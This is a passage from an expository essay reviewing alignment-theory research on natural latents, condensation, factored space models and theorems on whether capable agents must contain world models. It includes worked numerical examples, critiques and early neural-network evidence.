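Suppose Alice and Bob flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and treat the first 500 flips as X₁ and the rest as X₂. Each half gives the probability of heads to within about √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.02. If the true probability is 0.7, one half might contain 352 heads and the other 345, giving estimates of 0.704 and 0.690. Mediation holds exactly because the halves are independent given the bias, but redundancy holds only approximately because neither half determines the bias exactly.

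A coarser latent does better on redundancy. Suppose Alice's latent is which of ten equal bands (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) contains the bias, and every bias was equally likely at the start. Either half then leaves about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the band, compared with 3.3 bits before the flips. By the theorem, any latent of Bob's that fully explains the connection between the halves leaves at most about 0.9 bits of uncertainty about the band. But the bands don't quite satisfy mediation, because a high count in one half still hints at where in the band the bias lies. Narrower bands improve mediation but worsen redundancy.

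Wentworth and Lorell work out an even coarser case. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

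The paper also proves a converse, that natural latents are the only ones for which Alice can guarantee a translation whatever latent Bob uses. Bob can use any latent that satisfies mediation, and X₁ itself is one, because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice can therefore guarantee a translation only if X₁ determines her latent. The same argument applies to X₂, and the two requirements together are the redundancy condition. A scientist could in principle use this result to check whether a concept will survive into a theory that nobody has thought of yet.

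Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, though. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree 90% of the time. The second station's report doesn't determine any fact about the first's with certainty, so only a constant satisfies redundancy, and a constant explains none of their agreement. The first station's report would explain all of it, but that report fails redundancy because 0.47 of its one bit remains uncertain given the second station's report. The theorem also doesn't show that a mind will use natural latents where they exist. Wentworth and Lorell instead offer the intuition that a system that can pass along only limited information has a reason to represent a natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that explains the connection between two observations.

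### What the yearly updates record

Wentworth's updates to *The Plan* are an unusually open record of one line of research. In 2023 he wanted to know which structures many minds would use as concepts, how to measure those structures, and how trained systems represent them. By the end of 2025 he had a precise partial answer to the first question and no answer to the third.

The 2025 update lists a few pieces as settled "to varying extents", including the Telephone Theorem, natural latents and two techniques based on natural latents. One technique divides a summary of a system into parts, for example by describing a circuit as separate wires and transistors. The other identifies clusters of similar things.

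Larger gaps remain in the theory. Natural latents specify what information has to pass between parts of a system but leave largely open how to represent it. For a gas, they might identify pressure, volume and temperature as the relevant variables, but they would not give the law that relates them. Wentworth and Lorell also can't yet generate a realistic sample of the small-scale details from a summary.

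They also want to know why engineers and scientists in so many fields draw diagrams of boxes joined by lines. If every good high-level description has this form, there should be a theorem that explains why. One reader suggested that people draw these diagrams because they can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. A diagram explaining why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C would need far too many arrows, so chemists run a simulation instead. If the reader is right, the diagrams reveal more about human minds than about the world.

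Wentworth says that how networks store what they learn is a much more open question. He would like to find out how training imprints the world's structure on a network, without having to know that structure in advance. Researchers could then examine trained networks to find out which abstractions are natural. He expects this work to require singular learning theory, the geometric approach that Daniel Murfet brought into alignment research.

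Another reader pointed out that the basic version of that theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting of a network, while real training improves one network in small steps. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts. If none of them helps until all are in place, training takes time exponential in 1,000. If training can add them in useful groups of at most 50, the time is exponential only in 50. What a network learns would then depend on the steps training takes to reach a solution as well as on the solution itself, although the reader had not worked this out formally.

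Wentworth and Lorell spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents. In 2025 they shifted their main effort to finding the next foothold. They thought natural latents could probably take them a little further, but that more work would remain. Their updates don't yet show whether natural latents are a sound solution to one part of a large problem or a result that leads nowhere.

### Does the theory rest on too few cases?

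In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique of Wentworth's work on abstraction, arguing that his theorems did not establish the hypothesis's main claims about minds, that important results held only in infinite limits and that there were too few experiments. The error bound in the 2025 paper largely resolves the complaint about limits, since it applies to finite cases such as Carol's coin. The paper makes less progress on the other two complaints, because Alice and Bob are ideal Bayesian reasoners and it reports no experiments on real minds or networks.

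A reader of the 2025 update made a different objection, that Wentworth and Lorell jump from a few examples straight to a general theory, as Francis Bacon said Aristotle's followers did. The reader had tried to classify the concepts people use and thought natural latents lumped together very different ones, such as a particular tree and the category of trees. Another participant agreed and compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy. This person guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell, and would have believed a figure of 1,000 but not 100.

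The paper's examples come from a narrow range, including a coin, a die, a gas and the colour of a bicycle in a photograph. This is an objection to the claim that the theorem's conditions capture most of the concepts that matter. It doesn't count against the proof, because the theorem holds for any variables that meet those conditions. Wentworth and Lorell could answer the objection by measuring how well each concept in a large sample of ordinary concepts satisfies mediation and redundancy.

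The first reader also doubted that the most important concepts for alignment are natural in this sense. Love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so an AI system with a different design might have no use for them. A system that predicts people well would presumably still need to represent both in some form. Another participant noted that engineers might not be able to point to such concepts even if the system contains them.

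### Condensation and factored spaces

In 2025, Sam Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI, proposed condensation, a theory that addresses many of the same problems. It treats concepts as a filing system. Someone stores what they know in notes, labels each note with the questions it helps answer, and tries to minimize the reading needed to answer any set of questions.

Suppose two newspapers each carry the same national story and one local story of their own, and each story is a single yes or no. The best filing system has a shared note for the national story and a private note for each local one. A reader then needs two bits for either paper and three for both. Putting the national story in both private notes would mean reading four bits to get both papers, while putting everything in the shared note would mean reading three to get just one. Eisenstat proved that any two filing systems close to the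 ideal must store approximately the same information in corresponding notes. Wentworth and Lorell reached the same kind of conclusion.

For two observations and an ideal filing system, the shared note is exactly a natural latent. The notes for each newspaper contain no more information than the newspaper itself, so each newspaper determines its notes, including the shared one. This gives redundancy. The notes for both newspapers together contain no more information than the two newspapers do, so the private notes have nothing in common beyond what the shared note explains. This gives mediation.

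The theories differ when there are three newspapers and only the first two carry a regional story in addition to the national one. No single latent is natural for all three, because the national story doesn't explain why the first two agree about regional news, and a latent that includes the regional story can't be recovered from the third. Condensation handles this easily with a note shared by only the first two papers. Wentworth and Lorell can get a similar effect by looking for separate natural latents over different groups of observations. Nobody seems to have published a general theorem that converts one theory's error bounds into the other's.

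Garrabrant, Lang, Eisenstat and others published a theory of factored space models in 2024. It describes the world as a set of independent factors and treats every other variable as a function of them. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. In the newspaper example, the three stories are the factors, and the first newspaper's history consists of the national story and its own local one. Variables whose histories don't overlap are independent whatever the probabilities of the factors. They also proved the converse, that variables which are independent for every choice of probabilities have histories that don't overlap.

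This distinguishes real separation between variables from independence that arises by coincidence. If someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they match, the record is independent of the first coin only because the second coin is exactly fair. If the second coin instead landed heads 90% of the time, a match would be 90% likely when the first coin landed heads and 10% likely when it landed tails.

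The newspapers' national story is a natural latent whatever the probabilities of the three stories. But variables can share a factor without having a natural latent. If the first newspaper printed only whether the national and local answers were the same, its history would still include the national story, but nobody could recover that story from the newspaper. The theories are therefore connected in simple cases but not equivalent. The people involved also overlap, since Lang had been one of Wentworth's critics and Eisenstat worked on both alternatives.

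### Must a capable agent have a model of its world?

Even if many minds would form the same concepts, a capable agent might rely on well-trained reactions instead of a model of its environment. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people apply the term "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system, and even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model. Theorists who try to prove that agents need a world model usually mean something narrower, such as the probability of each possible next situation given the current situation and the agent's action.

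In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They showed only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator always responds the same way to the same state. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would count as a model by this standard. Wentworth explained this weakness in a 2021 forum post.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved a more convincing result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that still makes good decisions after any of a large set of changes to its environment, such as someone fixing a variable at a certain value. An observer who knows the agent's utility function can use those decisions to reconstruct the causes and probabilities of everything that affects the agent's utility.

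For example, suppose an agent earns 1 point for correctly betting on whether a light will be on. The light is normally on with probability 0.8. An observer who doesn't know this announces that they will force the light off with probability q, so it will be on with probability 0.8 × (1 − q). A perfect agent switches its bet from "on" to "off" when q passes 0.375. Both bets are equally likely to win at that point, so the observer can calculate the unknown probability as 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. Similar experiments on several variables also reveal which variables cause which others.

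The theorem has rare exceptions, in environments so finely balanced that some variable never affects the average utility. If the agent makes small mistakes, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to them, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt demonstrated the method on 1,000 simulated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. A bigger limitation is that the theorem applies only when the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which is true of a weather forecaster but not of a robot.

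Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, removed this limitation by varying the agent's goals instead of its environment. They assume a world with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can observe every state and reach any state from any other. The agent must choose its actions without randomising and, for every goal of up to n sequential steps, succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

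The observer can learn how often a lever opens a door by giving the agent an either-or goal. The agent meets the goal if it presses a red button and then opens the door at most k times in ten pulls, or if it presses a green button and then opens the door more than k times in ten pulls. A good agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. If the lever works 70% of the time, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so the agent switches from green to red at k = 7 as k increases. The observer then estimates the lever's success rate as (7 − ½) / 10 = 0.65, close to the true 0.7. By repeating this for every action and state, the observer recovers the whole model without looking inside the agent.

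If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.0075 when n is 10,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible on goals of 10,001 steps reveals the probability to within about 0.02. But if a transition happens once in a thousand times, the error for the agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 could be nearly five times the probability itself, so such an agent may know almost nothing about rare disasters.

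An agent that cares only about the next step needs no model. If all actions have the same effects, for instance, any choice is optimal, so those effects can't be inferred from the agent's choice. Richens and colleagues also show that the 2024 theorem requires an agent to know more than theirs does. An agent can reach every goal by knowing how often two simultaneous events occur together, without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know the causal direction only if somebody may interfere with one of the events.

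### What the world-model theorems leave open

Richens and colleagues tested their method on a random world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some of the goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them.

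Each agent already had an explicit model, which it had estimated from its training data and consulted to answer every question. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a model from an agent that has one, but it can't show that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

The theorem covers agents of any design, which weakens its conclusion. An enormous table listing a good move for every goal and history would satisfy the assumptions, and the observer could recover the probabilities from it too. Richens and colleagues say they proved that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. So the result doesn't solve Altair's agent structure problem, which requires a way to rule out such tables.

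*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem and shows how little skill the agent needs for the proof to work. Santiago Cifuentes, who works at Dovetail, Altair's research group, first allows agents that choose at random. Such an agent must succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent, because one that tossed a coin between the two buttons would always do at least half as well as the best agent while its choices revealed nothing.

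Cifuentes then proves the result for agents that can't fully see their surroundings. It holds even for an agent that sees the same thing everywhere and so can't tell where it is, because the goals set no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the lever the required number of times, so its only real decision is which button to press at the start. To make that decision, it needs to know one probability and do some arithmetic. He warns that the theorem might become false if the agent also had to be quick. It can also fail if the goals refer to what the agent sees instead of the true state of the world.

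His last theorem uses much simpler goals, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose a lever works 80% of the time. The probability of seven successes in a row is 0.21, of one failure 0.20, and of eight successes in a row 0.17. An ideal agent therefore prefers seven successes to one failure but one failure to eight successes. From these two choices alone, an observer can conclude that the lever works between 79% and 82% of the time. Richens and colleagues had used similar goals in their experiment with a weaker guarantee. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, compared with 1/√n in the original theorem. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.001 instead of 0.01 when n is 10,000.

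### Evidence from neural networks

Most of the evidence from neural networks concerns the general hypotheses rather than these theorems. Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and others that compared how different networks represent the same images and captions. It measured whether items that are closest neighbours in one network are also closest neighbours in another. Larger and more capable language models agreed more with vision models, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests. But the highest agreement between the two kinds of network was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The networks had also learned from data that people selected, so some of the agreement may reflect human concepts in the data.

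Natural latents have had much less testing. Wentworth and Lorell have tried their mathematics on an image-generating network, but their 2025 paper reports no results from such a network. Condensation and factored spaces remain purely mathematical as far as published work shows.

The best-known experiment on world models came before the theorems. In 2022 Kenneth Li and others trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to match. This shows that the network used its representation, which neither world-model theorem can establish. However, the network represented the current state of the board, while Richens and colleagues are interested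 in models of how actions change the state. They add that reading a network in this way can be ambiguous, because some of the apparent knowledge may lie in the tool used to read it.

Richens and colleagues' method could be applied to a neural network with no built-in world model, because researchers have trained such networks to follow goals written in the formal language the method uses. If the theorem describes these networks well, the probabilities it recovers should become more accurate as the networks learn to handle longer goals.

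### Who builds on whom

The world-model theorems pass the first two checks on whether research accumulates. Eight months after the 2025 paper appeared, Cifuentes used its lemmas and extended its theorem to agents that choose at random. Natural latents developed from the Telephone Theorem's idea that lasting information must exist in many places, but the 2025 proofs don't depend on that theorem. Among the theories of abstraction, the link between natural latents and condensation in the two-variable case is the closest to an equivalence.

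Forum research and mainstream machine learning now influence each other. Richens and colleagues published their theorem at a leading machine learning conference and cited Wentworth's forum post on Conant and Ashby, and Dovetail then built on their work. People from both communities therefore know about the flaw in the older regulator theorem and use this negative result. Outside researchers have used natural latents less, and most of the people working on related theories already knew one another.

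None of this research has yet passed the fifth check. Richens and colleagues' algorithm could become a tool for examining AI systems whose inner workings are secret, since it needs only the systems' choices, but so far they have used it only in a world with 20 states. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem could become a test of whether a concept in a network has a reliable human translation, but someone would first have to find the concept and choose the two observations to compare.
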